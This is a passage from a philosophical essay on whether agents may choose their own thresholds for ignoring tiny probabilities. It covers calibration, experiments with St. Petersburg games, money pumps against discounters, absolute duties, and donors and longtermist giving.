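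Miriam Schoenfield answered in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people have standards for forming beliefs from evidence and trust those standards to lead them to the truth. A juror whose standards support a belief in guilt will think that belief is more likely to be true. She should therefore refuse the pill, since half the time it would give her a belief she regards as probably false. She can still accept that someone with different standards could rationally hold that belief.

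Now suppose a pill would give Ana a random threshold from the permitted range. She has a similar reason to refuse it, since a lower threshold might lead her to give up saving a thousand lives for certain in exchange for a chance she doesn't think worth counting. Ben should refuse it too, because a higher threshold might lead him to ignore chances he thinks are worth many lives. Each can defend their own threshold even if they accept that the other's is rational. This partly answers the worry about large stakes, because Ana doesn't think her decision could just as well have gone the other way.

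The analogy fails because the jurors disagree about a fact, and a confession or new evidence might show which of them was right. Ana and Ben agree on the facts. If Ben takes his gamble and saves nobody, that doesn't show his threshold was wrong, because he expected to fail. If he succeeds, Ana can say he was extraordinarily lucky. A record of past successes couldn't settle their dispute, unless perhaps it covered billions of similar gambles, and Ana's threshold was never meant for someone who could take that many.

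Schoenfield's jurors also start with standards, whereas Monton's agent has to choose a threshold. Until she does, she has none by which to judge the pill, so she might as well take it. Schoenfield's argument therefore gives Ana a reason to keep her threshold but no guidance on choosing it. The argument also supports too many thresholds. Once the mine owner has adopted Buffon's, he can use it to reject the alternatives, and someone with a threshold of one half could do the same.

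### Working back from cases

Ana may also answer that she found her threshold by thinking about cases. According to Rethink Priorities, Monton derives his own threshold this way. He is willing to pay $50 for the St. Petersburg game and works back from that price to 1 in 2 quadrillion. If a critic asks why he doesn't use one in a million, he can answer that he would then value the game at only $19. If the critic suggests 1 in 10^30, he can say that the resulting price, $99, is too high.

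We can also apply this method, called calibration, to the mine owner by asking whether he would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of his daughter's death to save the same amount of money. If he is sure that he wouldn't, his threshold must be below 1 in 20,000, regardless of the threshold Buffon proposed. Calibration guards against excuses only if he relies on judgments about cases where he has nothing to gain from a particular answer.

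Firm judgments, however, tend to leave a wide range of thresholds to choose from. Suppose a woman is certain that she should refuse a mugger whose promise has a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true. She is also certain that she should spend a dollar to remove a 1 in 10 million chance that a faulty heater will kill her family. Her threshold must be somewhere between these two probabilities, but the higher is 100 million times the lower. She can narrow the range by considering harder cases, but she will be less sure of her answers to them.

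The judgments people feel surest about may hardly restrict the threshold. In a blog post, Pruss (2023) considers a St. Petersburg game that ends after a fixed number of flips and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. With enough flips, the game's expected value outweighs a decade of torture. Pruss finds it paradoxical that anyone should accept a decade of torture to play, and takes this to support Monton's view that we should neglect small probabilities.

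Suppose the prizes are happy days and one day of torture is as bad as 100 happy days are good. Each flip adds one happy day to the game's expected value, so it takes about 365,000 flips to make up for ten years of torture. Almost everyone will be certain that they should refuse to endure ten years of torture for a chance to play. Even a threshold of 10^-100,000 would let them refuse, because it excludes every flip after about the 332,000th. This certainty supports having some threshold, but it doesn't help anyone decide between Buffon's and Monton's.

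Rethink Priorities accepts that an agent can set her threshold by calibration, but thinks we might hope for an explanation of the judgments she relies on. If Monton has a reason for paying $50, that reason might justify his threshold directly. If he has none, the arbitrariness has only moved from the threshold to the price. Demanding too much explanation would be unfair, since most arguments in ethics eventually rely on judgments about cases. Monton's price also differs from a pick because he can't make himself feel that the game is worth $20 just by deciding to.

 

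Calibration makes a threshold less arbitrary by making it less a matter of choice. If Monton discovers his threshold by examining his judgments, he doesn't choose it, and he could get it wrong. The threshold would still be personal, because different people judge cases differently, but an agent could no longer adopt any threshold she liked within the permitted range.

### What people will pay for the game

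Calibration also assumes that people have a fairly stable threshold to discover. The economist Tibor Neugebauer looked for one in experiments reported in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. He asked how much people would pay for St. Petersburg games that stop after a limited number of tosses, with real money as an incentive. The limit is necessary because no experimenter could afford the largest prizes. It also makes it possible to test for a threshold, because people who ignore probabilities below a certain level should not pay more for extra tosses whose chance of being reached is lower than that.

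The expected value keeps rising as the limit on tosses rises. Condorcet studied a version of the St. Petersburg game that pays 1 unit if the first toss is heads, 2 if the first heads comes on the second toss, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on. If the game stops after at most N tosses and pays 2^N when they are all tails, its expected value is N/2 + 1. Raising the limit from 6 tosses to 20 raises the expected value from 4 to 11.

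Neugebauer and his colleagues ran classroom experiments at universities in Hannover and Granada, and a survey experiment in Hannover. In the first study, participants offered the same amount for every version of the game that allowed more than six tails in a row. Neugebauer concludes that participants neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. Two further studies tested where offers stop rising. The distribution of offers was the same for all games that included probabilities below 1 in 16 and prizes above 16 euros.

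He suggests that each person has their own threshold for neglecting probabilities, which is close to what Monton's view requires. But 1 in 16 can't be anyone's threshold for decisions in general. A person who ignored every probability below that would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. People who insure their homes against a 1 in 1,000 risk of fire aren't ignoring even that probability. Any thresholds the people in these experiments have probably depend on the stakes, whereas Monton wants people to discount small probabilities regardless of the utilities.

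The results may not involve a threshold. If Condorcet's units are euros, someone with no threshold and Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would pay about €1.47 for a game limited to four tosses, €1.49 for six, and €1.50 for no limit. An experimenter would have trouble distinguishing this person from someone who ignores the later tosses. Neugebauer argues that prizes this small are unlikely to have reached the limit of anyone's utility, but this argument doesn't rule out a smooth risk attitude.

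Other experiments he surveys also suggest different explanations. James Cox and colleagues offered 30 people the chance to play games capped at one to nine tosses, using their own money and paying 25 cents less than each game's expected value. Most were unwilling to play, and Cox and colleagues concluded that the majority were risk-averse. A threshold could not explain why anyone refused the one-toss game, since both outcomes have a probability of one half. William Bottom and colleagues collected hypothetical bids from students and from specialists in statistics, economics and management science. The median bids were close to the median payoff, as if people had based their bids on what they would typically win.

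The price people would pay for the game is therefore a doubtful guide to their thresholds. Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat reported that most of their students would pay only two or three dollars and that none would pay more than eight. If the prizes were 2^n dollars, Monton's method would give a student who offered $3 a threshold between 1 in 8 and 1 in 16. It is more likely that the students disliked risk, or doubted that anyone could pay the larger prizes, than that they would ignore a 1 in 20 chance of any outcome.

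Monton could accept all this, because his view is about how people should decide and doesn't require them to have stable thresholds already. Calibration does require something like that. If a woman's judgments about games, heaters and muggers imply different thresholds, she has to decide which judgments to trust, and a critic can ask why she trusted those.

### What sets the ends of the range

People can use risk attitudes, self-trust or calibration to defend thresholds that nobody should have, so permissivism depends heavily on the words "within reason". Permissivists need to explain why a threshold of one half, for example, is outside the permitted range. Without an explanation, the range is as arbitrary as the thresholds in it. But if they give one, a critic will ask why it doesn't narrow the range to a single threshold.

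Suppose the permissivist says that a threshold is too high if the risks it ignores would add up to a serious chance of disaster over a lifetime of 2.9 million decisions. She then has to say how large a chance is serious. The highest permitted threshold is about 1 in 290 million if a 1% chance is serious, and about 1 in 29 million if the chance must be 10%. Ana's threshold of 1 in 10 million is too high by either standard, since someone who faced a risk just below it at every decision would have about a 25% chance of disaster. The permissivist therefore needs a second threshold, for lifetime risks, to set the upper limit of the range for small probabilities, and a critic can ask what justifies that second threshold.

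In Rethink Priorities' account, the precision of the evidence sets the threshold. Some arbitrariness remains, but Rethink Priorities says it has been pushed back and counts this as progress. The permissivist can claim the same kind of progress, provided that the new question is easier than the old one. People have clearer views about whether a 25% chance of disaster is acceptable than about whether to ignore a chance of 1 in 10 million.

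The acceptable lifetime risk can't be entirely up to each agent, because the mine owner could then decide that a 90% risk was acceptable, and "within reason" would no longer restrict him. A defender of uniqueness will say that if something other than the agent's choice determines the acceptable lifetime risk, it might as well determine her threshold too.

A limit on lifetime risk sets only a maximum for the threshold. If a threshold of 1 in 290 million keeps the risk low enough, so does every lower threshold. Similarly, the need to refuse muggers sets only a minimum. If the most plausible promise a mugger can make has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, every threshold above that lets the agent refuse. Both requirements can be well justified and still leave a range of thresholds that satisfy them equally well.

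The lower limit on the threshold can also exceed the upper one. Someone who gives wild stories a probability of one in a million needs a threshold above that to refuse a mugger. But if she ignored a risk of about one in a million at each of her 2.9 million decisions, she could expect about three disasters in her lifetime. No threshold meets both requirements unless she becomes more sceptical of muggers.

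## Changing thresholds over time, and exploitation

An agent faces small probabilities all her life, so she has to apply a threshold many times. If 10^-15 and 10^-9 are both permitted thresholds, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't use the first today and the second tomorrow.

### Buying for a dollar and selling for a penny

Dana's threshold is 10^-15, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. On Monday a dealer offers her a lottery ticket for a dollar. It has a 10^-12 chance of winning 10^15 dollars, which is above her threshold, so she values the ticket at $1,000 and buys it. On Tuesday she raises her threshold to 10^-9, so she now ignores the chance of winning, although she has learned nothing new about the lottery and wants money as much as before. When the dealer offers her a penny for the ticket, she sells it. The tie-break in tail discounting doesn't apply, because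 a penny is better than nothing. She ends up 99 cents poorer than she was before she bought the ticket.

If Dana goes back to 10^-15 on Wednesday, the dealer can start again, and after a hundred rounds she will have lost $99. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to her at the time but together guarantee her a loss.

Dana's loss differs from that of a man who buys a concert ticket, stops liking the band and sells the ticket for a penny. Nobody thinks he is irrational, but he no longer wants what he bought, while Dana wants the prize as much as before and thinks it just as likely. If we asked her on Tuesday what was wrong with buying her ticket, she could only say that she had used a different threshold, which she still considers rational.

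She could protect her money by looking ahead. If she knows on Monday that she will change her threshold on Tuesday, and the draw is on Friday, she can see that buying the ticket will cost her 99 cents. So she doesn't buy it, although by Monday's threshold she is giving up something worth $1,000. She would even pay a lawyer $500 to keep the ticket from her until Friday, and she needs the lawyer only because she will change her own threshold.

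Someone who accepts uniqueness about thresholds can say that Dana made a mistake on at least one of the two days, since her situation didn't change. The other rivals of permissivism have more trouble saying this. If everyone has the same vague threshold and 10^-12 is a borderline case, she made no clear mistake on either day. The middle position Tarsney recommends lets agents have incomplete preferences, so Dana might prefer neither the ticket to a dollar nor a penny to the ticket. She could then make both trades without acting against any preference and still lose 99 cents.

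### A rule of constancy

Monton thinks a person's threshold should stay the same across contexts, but permissivism alone doesn't require this. It is a view about which thresholds are rational, so someone could use a different rational threshold every day without violating it. Without a rule against changing thresholds, Dana could change hers whenever she wanted an excuse to count or ignore a chance within the rational range.

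The obvious argument for a constant threshold is that Dana loses money without one. According to *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, such arguments aim to show that anyone who breaks a certain rule can face a decision in which they will act to their guaranteed disadvantage. Philosophers have used these arguments to defend acyclic preferences (those that don't go round in a circle) and conditionalization, the usual rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, replies that they fail to establish either.

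The argument in Dana's case is open to doubt. Suppose she always uses 10^-15 and her sister always uses 10^-9. A dealer buys a ticket from the sister for a penny and sells it to Dana for a dollar. The sisters have together lost 99 cents, but a permissivist thinks neither made a mistake. A defender of constancy therefore has to explain why the same two trades are irrational when one person makes both. The loss also supports only a weaker requirement than constancy, because Dana could adopt a new threshold every morning without losing anything, as long as she kept the tickets she had already bought.

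Schoenfield's defence of permissivism about belief suggests another argument. On Monday, Dana trusts her threshold, so she has a reason not to raise it: she would then ignore chances she now thinks are worth a lot. But once she has raised it and trusts the new threshold, she has an equally good reason not to lower it again. Trusting her current threshold can therefore explain why she should avoid a change she foresees, but not why she should reverse one she has already made.

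A third argument treats the threshold as part of a policy. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who reject fanaticism should add up repeated risks and choose a policy for the total. By its figures, a person has roughly a 1% chance of eventually being killed in a crash, so someone who wears a seatbelt on a 500-mile drive may be following a general commitment rather than weighing the risk of that drive. Such a policy works only if people stick to it, but limiting lifetime risk doesn't require a constant threshold. Someone who alternates between thresholds of 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion runs no more risk than someone who always uses 1 in a billion.

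Projects with several stages provide a better argument, because changing thresholds can waste money even when nobody exploits the change. Suppose a piece of research has a 10^-12 chance of an enormous benefit, but only if Dana pays $1,000 now and another $1,000 in a year. She would make both payments if she kept a threshold of 10^-15, and neither if she kept a threshold of 10^-9. But if she raises her threshold from 10^-15 to 10^-9 during the year, she makes only the first payment and the project can't succeed. Both thresholds rank this outcome below paying nothing.

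This is why keeping the same threshold can matter even if every threshold in the range is equally permissible. A country can sensibly choose to drive on the left or on the right, but its drivers can't switch sides whenever they like. Similarly, Dana's choices over time have to work together, and keeping one threshold is a simple way to make sure they do.

The argument supports only a presumption against changing one's threshold. Dana may discover that she misjudged the cases she used to work out her threshold of 10^-15. She could then raise it for good and sell the ticket, accepting the 99 cents as the cost of correcting a mistake. She could also change her threshold between projects without wasting anything. A permissivist who wants thresholds to be more constant needs a further argument.

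### Exploiting a fixed threshold

Keeping the same threshold doesn't protect Dana from every money pump. Kosonen describes one that works against any fixed threshold, whether the agent chose it or her situation determined it. It works because combining one gamble with another can push a probability below the threshold.

Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. She would rather have an even chance of $10 million than $1 million for certain. But suppose she gets whichever she chooses only if a raffle ticket with a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of winning wins. Her chance of the $10 million is then 0.75 in 10,000, which she ignores.

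| Prospect | Probability of the prize | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | $1 million |
| Coin flip for $10 million | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Ticket for $1 million | 1.5 in 10,000 | $150 |
| Ticket for a coin flip for $10 million | 0.75 in 10,000 | $0 |

She prefers the coin flip to the million, but prefers a ticket for the million to a ticket for the coin flip. This violates Independence, because each ticket mixes one of the original options with the same chance of getting nothing.

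A dealer can exploit these preferences in the Independence Money Pump:

1. The agent starts with the ticket for $1 million. The dealer says that if it wins, he will offer to exchange the million for the coin flip. For $10, he will cancel that later offer.
2. She knows that she would accept the coin flip if the ticket won. Keeping the later offer therefore amounts to holding a ticket for the coin flip, which she values at nothing.
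3. If she pays, she has a ticket for $1 million and is $10 poorer, which she values at $140. So she pays.

If she had refused both offers, she would have kept the same ticket and been $10 better off whether it won or lost. Someone who maximised expected utility would value the ticket with the later offer at $750 and refuse to pay.

The dealer can adapt the pump to any threshold by setting the ticket's chance of winning at one and a half times that threshold. With Monton's threshold, he would need to offer much larger prizes to make the fee seem worthwhile. He also has to know the agent's threshold, which may be easier when the agent is a machine.

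One way to escape that Kosonen considers is myopic choice, which means taking whatever looks best now without considering later choices. A myopic agent compares the two tickets for $1 million and keeps the free one. But the dealer can reverse the trades. Suppose she starts with the ticket for the coin flip, and he offers to swap it for a ticket for the $1 million if she pays $10. She accepts, since she values her own ticket at nothing. If the new ticket wins, he offers her the coin flip in place of the million, and she accepts again. She ends up with the prospect she started with, minus $10. An agent who looked ahead would refuse the first trade.

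Myopic choice can also lead the agent to pursue the tiny chances that discounting is meant to rule out. In another of Kosonen's examples, her threshold is just below 1 in 100. She first risks one cent for a 1 in 100 chance of $10. If she wins, she risks $10 for a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000, and if she wins again, she risks $10,000 for the same chance of $10 million. Each gamble looks good when the dealer offers it, but at the start she had only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the $10 million.

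Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent decides at the start that she will refuse the coin flip, so she has no reason to pay to cancel the offer. If the ticket wins, she keeps her million, even though she would then prefer the flip. That seems tolerable, but Kosonen shows that resolute choice has much worse results when the gamble involves a serious loss.

Suppose the agent will receive a dollar unless an event with a 2 in 10,000 chance occurs. If it occurs, she can walk away with nothing or take a gamble with a 49% chance of ten years of torture and a 51% chance of a dollar. At the start, planning to take the gamble gives her a 0.98 in 10,000 chance of torture, which she ignores. Planning to walk away gives her a 2 in 10,000 chance of missing the dollar, which she takes into account. So she plans to take the gamble. If the event occurs and she is resolute, she sticks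 to her plan and accepts a 49% chance of torture for a 51% chance of a dollar.

An expected utility maximiser would do this only if ten years of torture were barely worse than losing a dollar. Kosonen adds that even an agent who isn't resolute would commit herself to the gamble at the start if she could. This objection is more serious than the lost $10 because it doesn't depend on the view that only irrational people can fall for money pumps.

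Under self-regulation, a policy proposed by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent avoids, where possible, any option that could lead by rational steps to a result she wouldn't have chosen at the start. Kosonen applies it to plans because the results of the raffle are uncertain. The agent's favorite plan is to refuse both offers. But if she refuses the first offer, she will later accept the coin flip, and if she accepts the first offer, she pays $10. Both options lead to plans she wouldn't have chosen, so self-regulation gives her no guidance.

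She might adopt a narrower rule of never paying for a plan she could have for free. She would then refuse to pay the $10, but she could still pay too much in other cases. Suppose she starts with the ticket for the coin flip. The dealer will sell her a ticket for a $1 million prize at $10 if she agrees to be offered the coin flip later, or at $20 without that offer. She pays $20 because she knows she would accept the flip, though she could have bought the cheaper ticket and refused the flip. A rule against paying more than necessary for the same plan would prevent this, but Kosonen points out that the rule no longer applies if the chances of winning differ very slightly.

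A discounter can reply that refusing both offers was never an option for her, since she was going to accept the coin flip. Kosonen answers that only the discounter's own preferences ruled out that plan, and the argument is meant to show that those preferences are irrational. In reply to a related objection from Isaacs, Smith and Monton say that agents should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Kosonen thinks this doesn't help, and that seems right, because the pump needs only one raffle and at most one coin flip.

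Under permissivism, the agent still faces this problem if she keeps her threshold fixed. If she can change it, she can escape the dealer by lowering it to 0.7 in 10,000, so that she values the ticket with the later offer at $750. The dealer can then offer her new odds, but she can change her threshold again.

The same is true of a milder money pump. Suppose she has a 0.99999 in 10,000 chance of winning $10 million and can pay $900 to raise it to 1.00001 in 10,000. She ignores the original chance because it is just below her threshold, but the new one is just above it and worth about $1,000 to her. She therefore pays, although the increase adds only two cents to the expected value. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the Independence Money Pump because she gets a slightly better chance for her money. If she were free to lower her threshold a little, she could count the chance she already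 had and keep the $900.

If her threshold had to stay constant, she could not escape exploitation this way. Without that rule, she can change her threshold whenever it would cost her money, so it has little effect on what she does.

### Cycles, and the fanatic's losses

Discounters need a way to ignore long shots without ignoring lotteries in which every outcome is improbable. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any way of doing this leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of standard decision theory or to cyclic preferences. Tail discounting has the first problem, since it recommends Barrett's research when there is already a 0.01 chance of an equally good outcome. Applying the threshold to the difference a choice makes avoids that verdict but leads to cycles. Barrett gives an example with a threshold of 0.05. An agent who has $1 million for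 certain will give up a 0.05 chance of it for a sure $50, because she ignores a chance that small. She then makes the same trade again. But her new position differs from the original by a 0.1 chance of $1 million, which she does not ignore, so she pays to go back. If each trade costs her $10, she ends up where she started with $30 less.

Looking ahead may not protect the agent from exploitation. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) defends a money pump that works against agents with cyclic preferences even if they foresee their later choices. Cibinel's dilemma applies whether or not the agent chose her threshold, because a dealer can adjust the odds to any threshold.

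Barrett accepts that discounters face money pumps but argues that fanatics face worse ones. Suppose a fanatic owns a St. Petersburg game. She pays a small amount to exchange it for another game, played with a different coin, in which every prize is a dollar higher. The dealer then plays the second game and tells her what it paid. The payout is finite, and she values the original game above any finite amount, so she will pay any price the dealer names to go back. An agent who used tail discounting with Buffon's threshold would value the original game at about $14, so she would go back if the second game paid $3 but not if it paid $33.

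The comparison helps discounters against fanatics, but not against people who put an upper limit on utility, which Barrett notes can avoid these inconsistencies. The fanatic's pump also requires a game with infinitely many prizes, which nobody can offer. The pumps against discounters need only a few ordinary gambles, although with Monton's threshold the prizes would have to be unrealistically large.

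### Moving the threshold to fit the case

Barrington considers whether people who ignore tiny probabilities can avoid bad verdicts by adjusting their threshold to the decision. Barrington's examples mostly involve absolute duties, which no amount of benefit can justify breaking, though agents may ignore a small enough risk of breaking them.

Boris and Doris are military commanders with a duty not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and both ignore probabilities below 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people, so he must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people and the other with 101. The chance of hitting each is 0.002, so under naive discounting she ignores both possibilities and fires.

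Lowering the threshold when there are more outcomes would stop Doris, but it creates a problem in the case of a third commander, Morris. The chance that his missile will go astray is just below 0.003, which is low enough to ignore, so he may fire. Suppose he will also win one of a thousand different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome now has a probability below 0.001, so he has to lower his threshold to count any of them. But then he must also count the risk of killing civilians, so adding the prizes makes the test impermissible.

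Tail discounting handles both cases without moving the threshold. Doris has a 0.004 chance of killing at least 99 people, so she can't ignore it. Morris ignores the accident and a few of the best prizes, but counts the rest.

In another of Barrington's examples, a doctor has a duty not to kill her patients but may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and a dose she has turned pink with a chemical has a 1 in a million chance. She ignores both risks, so she is indifferent between the doses. If killing a patient is infinitely bad, she can't break the tie by expected value, because both doses have an expected value of minus infinity.

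Suppose she moves her threshold to 1 in 50 million, so that only the pink dose's risk counts. She now prefers the ordinary dose to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the pink dose. Then a blue vaccine arrives with a risk of 1 in a billion. To make it the best option, she lowers her threshold again, to somewhere between the blue dose's risk and the ordinary dose's. But she now prefers no vaccine to the ordinary dose. Adding the blue vaccine has reversed her preference between two options that haven't changed. Barrington objects that this violates the principle that adding an option shouldn't change how an agent ranks the others.

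A discounter might instead use a different threshold for each act. In Barrington's example, a woman has promised not to play the trumpet when her housemate is at home, and there is a 1 in 365 chance that he is. Her threshold is 1 in 350, so she ignores that chance and may play. A rich friend then offers her a bet that pays her $1 billion if the housemate is at home and loses her a penny if he isn't. She should obviously take the bet, but with the same threshold she ignores the chance of winning. Perhaps she should use a lower threshold for betting than for playing.

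To test this idea, Barrington combines the two acts. If she plays a gold trumpet, she also accepts the bet, and if she plays a silver one, she declines it. The gold trumpet ought to be better, but she prefers the silver one whichever threshold she uses for the gold one. With a high threshold, she ignores the chance of the $1 billion, so the gold trumpet just costs her a penny. With a low threshold, she counts that chance but also the chance of breaking an absolute duty, which outweighs any amount of money.

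This objection is strongest for people with absolute duties. If breaking the promise were only as bad as losing $1,000, a low threshold would give the right answer, since the bet is worth about $2.7 million. But the woman would still count the chance that her housemate is at home when considering one trumpet and ignore it when considering the other.

Permissivism makes this kind of manipulation easier. Someone who thinks an agent's situation fixes her threshold can ask what changed between one vaccine and the next to justify moving it. A permissivist who doesn't require the threshold to stay constant can't object, as long as every threshold the doctor uses is within the permitted range. If permissivism did require this, the doctor would have to keep one threshold for all three vaccines. If it stays at 1 in 50 million when the blue vaccine arrives, she still prefers the ordinary dose to no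 vaccine, but she has no reason to prefer the blue dose to the ordinary one, even though the blue dose is ten times safer.

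## People with different thresholds, and choices made for others

In the money pumps, the agent herself loses money because of her threshold. When her decision determines whether other people live or die, they have a stake in her threshold too, and a permissivist has to explain why the agent may still choose it.

### Two donors

Ella and Frank have the same evidence and care equally about every life. Each has a grant that can either save 10 lives for certain or buy a 10^-12 chance of saving 10^16 lives. Ella uses Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16, so she counts the chance, values it at 10,000 lives and takes it. Frank's threshold is 10^-6, so he ignores the chance and saves the 10 lives. He would make the same choice with a threshold of 10^-9, which may suit anyone who thinks 10^-6 is outside the permitted range.

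Permissivism implies that both donors are rational, but people can be rational and still act wrongly. A man who cares only about his own comfort, for example, may be rational to pursue it. So the ten people Ella leaves to die can accept that she is rational and still complain. She can't answer them by appealing to the facts or to the value of a life, because Frank agrees with her about both and would have saved them.

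A permissivist might reply that morality already leaves donors a lot of freedom. Few people think it wrong to support a hospital rather than a school. But that freedom usually lets donors act on what they care about, and Ella and Frank care about the same thing. It is also easier for both choices to be permissible than for each to be better than the other, which is why Kosonen doubts that people may choose their thresholds in ethics. Saving the ten can't be both better and worse than taking the chance, unless "better" means something different for each donor.

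Permitting both choices also causes a problem. If Frank could secretly redirect Ella's grant, by his threshold he would save ten lives and lose nothing. Ella would have a similar reason to redirect his. A morality that permits both choices therefore needs a rule against interfering, and the rule can't depend on which result is better, because each donor thinks interfering would produce the better result.

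If each donor simply applies their own threshold, they can also end up with a result that both of them think is worse. Suppose their grants could achieve different things:

| Grant | Lives saved for certain | Lives saved with a probability of 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ella's | 1,000 | 10^16 |
| Frank's | 10 | 10^18 |

If each chooses alone, Ella takes her long shot and Frank saves his ten. Suppose instead they agree that she will save the 1,000 and he will take the chance of saving 10^18. Frank ignores both long shots, so by his count the agreement saves 1,000 lives instead of 10. Ella expects the two grants to save about a million lives instead of about 10,000. Both prefer the agreement, although each must choose the option that is worse under their own threshold.

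### Which decisions about the far future depend on the threshold

Kosonen examines whether discounting undermines longtermism, the view that our most important decisions matter mainly because of their possible effects on the far future. The main example is Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away. If she spends it on mosquito nets, she can expect to save about 2.5 lives. She could instead try to make human extinction, or something as bad, slightly less likely over the next hundred years. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to the difference her money would make.

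| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the risk | Threshold of 10^-6 | Threshold of 10^-12 | Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making artificial intelligence safer | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | counts | counts |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The figures are rough. The first assumes that artificial intelligence has a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of safety work would cut that chance by a hundredth. In a survey that Kosonen cites, the experts' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Using 5% instead would make Shivani's contribution fifty times larger, but someone with Frank's threshold would still ignore it.

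Even if the chance counts, whether it is worth more than the nets depends on how many people there will be to benefit. Kosonen assumes a constant population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years. On that assumption, the work on artificial intelligence does better than the nets if humanity can expect to last at least 265 years, and preventing pandemics does better if humanity can expect to last about 900,000 years.

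The table applies the threshold to the difference Shivani makes. Tail discounting gives different answers, because it ignores only the best and worst outcomes. Extinction in the near future probably falls somewhere in the middle of the ranking, because the future could be worse than extinction if it contains enough suffering, or better if lives go well, and neither possibility seems very unlikely. The agent therefore counts even a minute change in the probability of extinction. Her threshold may still exclude the very best futures, such as those in which humanity settles other planets, but the work on artificial intelligence would do better than the nets even without them. Ella and Frank could both support that work under tail discounting.

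Shivani's threshold therefore matters much more if she applies it to the difference she makes. This way of discounting has other problems besides the cycles it can produce. Kosonen describes two space programs that cost the same and could extend humanity's one billion remaining years. The first gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second is identical except that it gives only two billion years in half of the cases where the first would give five billion. Suppose an agent compares each program with doing nothing and has a threshold just above 2%. She ignores both programs' chances of five billion years and counts only their chances of two billion, which are 3% for the first and 4% for the second. She therefore prefers the second program, even though the first is at least as good in every case and better in some.

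The threshold matters less for larger decisions. On the same assumptions, a foundation that spends $1 billion making artificial intelligence safer reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which both Ella and Frank would count. The threshold also doesn't determine whether extinction deserves attention at all. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 6, which is above any reasonable threshold.

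The threshold mostly affects people who make small contributions, and dividing a gift can change whether it counts. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for asteroids, reduced the risk of extinction by an estimated 1 in 2 quadrillion or more for every $100 it spent. The lowest estimate equals Monton's threshold. For donors who used that threshold, a single gift of $100 would have reduced the risk enough to count, but gifts of $50 from two donors would not.

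### When negligible chances add up

In a case that Kosonen calls Celebratory Gunfire, someone fires into the air above a crowd. Everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. Suppose there are a million people and a 50% chance that it hits one of them. Each person then has a 1 in 2 million chance of being hit. If they all use Frank's threshold, they all ignore the risk and prefer that the gun is fired.

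According to the *ex ante* Pareto principle, an option that offers everyone a better prospect is better overall. Kosonen argues that discounters have to reject this principle, because otherwise they would permit terrible harms in return for trivial benefits. That seems right, and permissivism gives them another reason. If half the crowd used Ella's threshold instead, those people would count the risk and might object to the shot. But the bullet is equally dangerous whichever thresholds the crowd uses. The person with the gun should consider the 50% chance of hitting somebody, which is above everyone's threshold.

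Kosonen allows an exception for people trying to benefit someone in particular. Parents may ignore a tiny chance that affects their own child, even if many other parents face the same choice and the chances add up, but a government deciding for all the children could not ignore those chances.

Ignoring tiny chances that add up also causes trouble when people try to prevent a harm. In Kosonen's Asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has only a tiny chance of success and costs a little to use. Suppose there are 30 million systems, each with an independent 1 in 10 million chance. If every operator launches, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95%. But an operator with Frank's threshold ignores her own system's chance, so she doesn't launch, to save the cost. If all the operators reason this way,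 none of them launches and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

Derek Parfit called this kind of case an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by those same standards. The operators are unselfish and all want to save the Earth. Lower thresholds would help, since operators like Ella would then launch. Like the dilemma of the towns and the new chemical, this is in practice mainly a problem for people with high thresholds.

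Kosonen's solution, Collective Difference-Making, is that agents should consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen gives two readings of it. On the first, each operator must choose a threshold low enough to avoid the dilemma. This reduces the freedom permissivism gives her, because the number of other operators limits how high her threshold may be. On the second, she keeps her threshold but applies it to the probability that at least one system succeeds. Monton and Smith make a similar proposal for a series of choices by one person.

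The proposal doesn't bring back Pascal's Mugging, even if a billion people meet the same mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so the probability that anyone gains is no higher for a billion victims than for one. That probability rises with the number of victims only if their chances of gaining are sufficiently independent.

However, the proposal violates Separability, the principle that what happens in distant places shouldn't change how we rank options that make no difference there. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system that will almost certainly fail. If each operator considers only her own planet, none of them launches, and probably every planet is lost. If an operator considers all the planets, she launches, but only because of choices on distant planets that she can't affect. An agent who considers everybody's choices may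 also find that she can hardly ever ignore tiny probabilities. And since nobody knows how many people, or intelligent aliens, face similar choices, she may be unable to tell whether she can.

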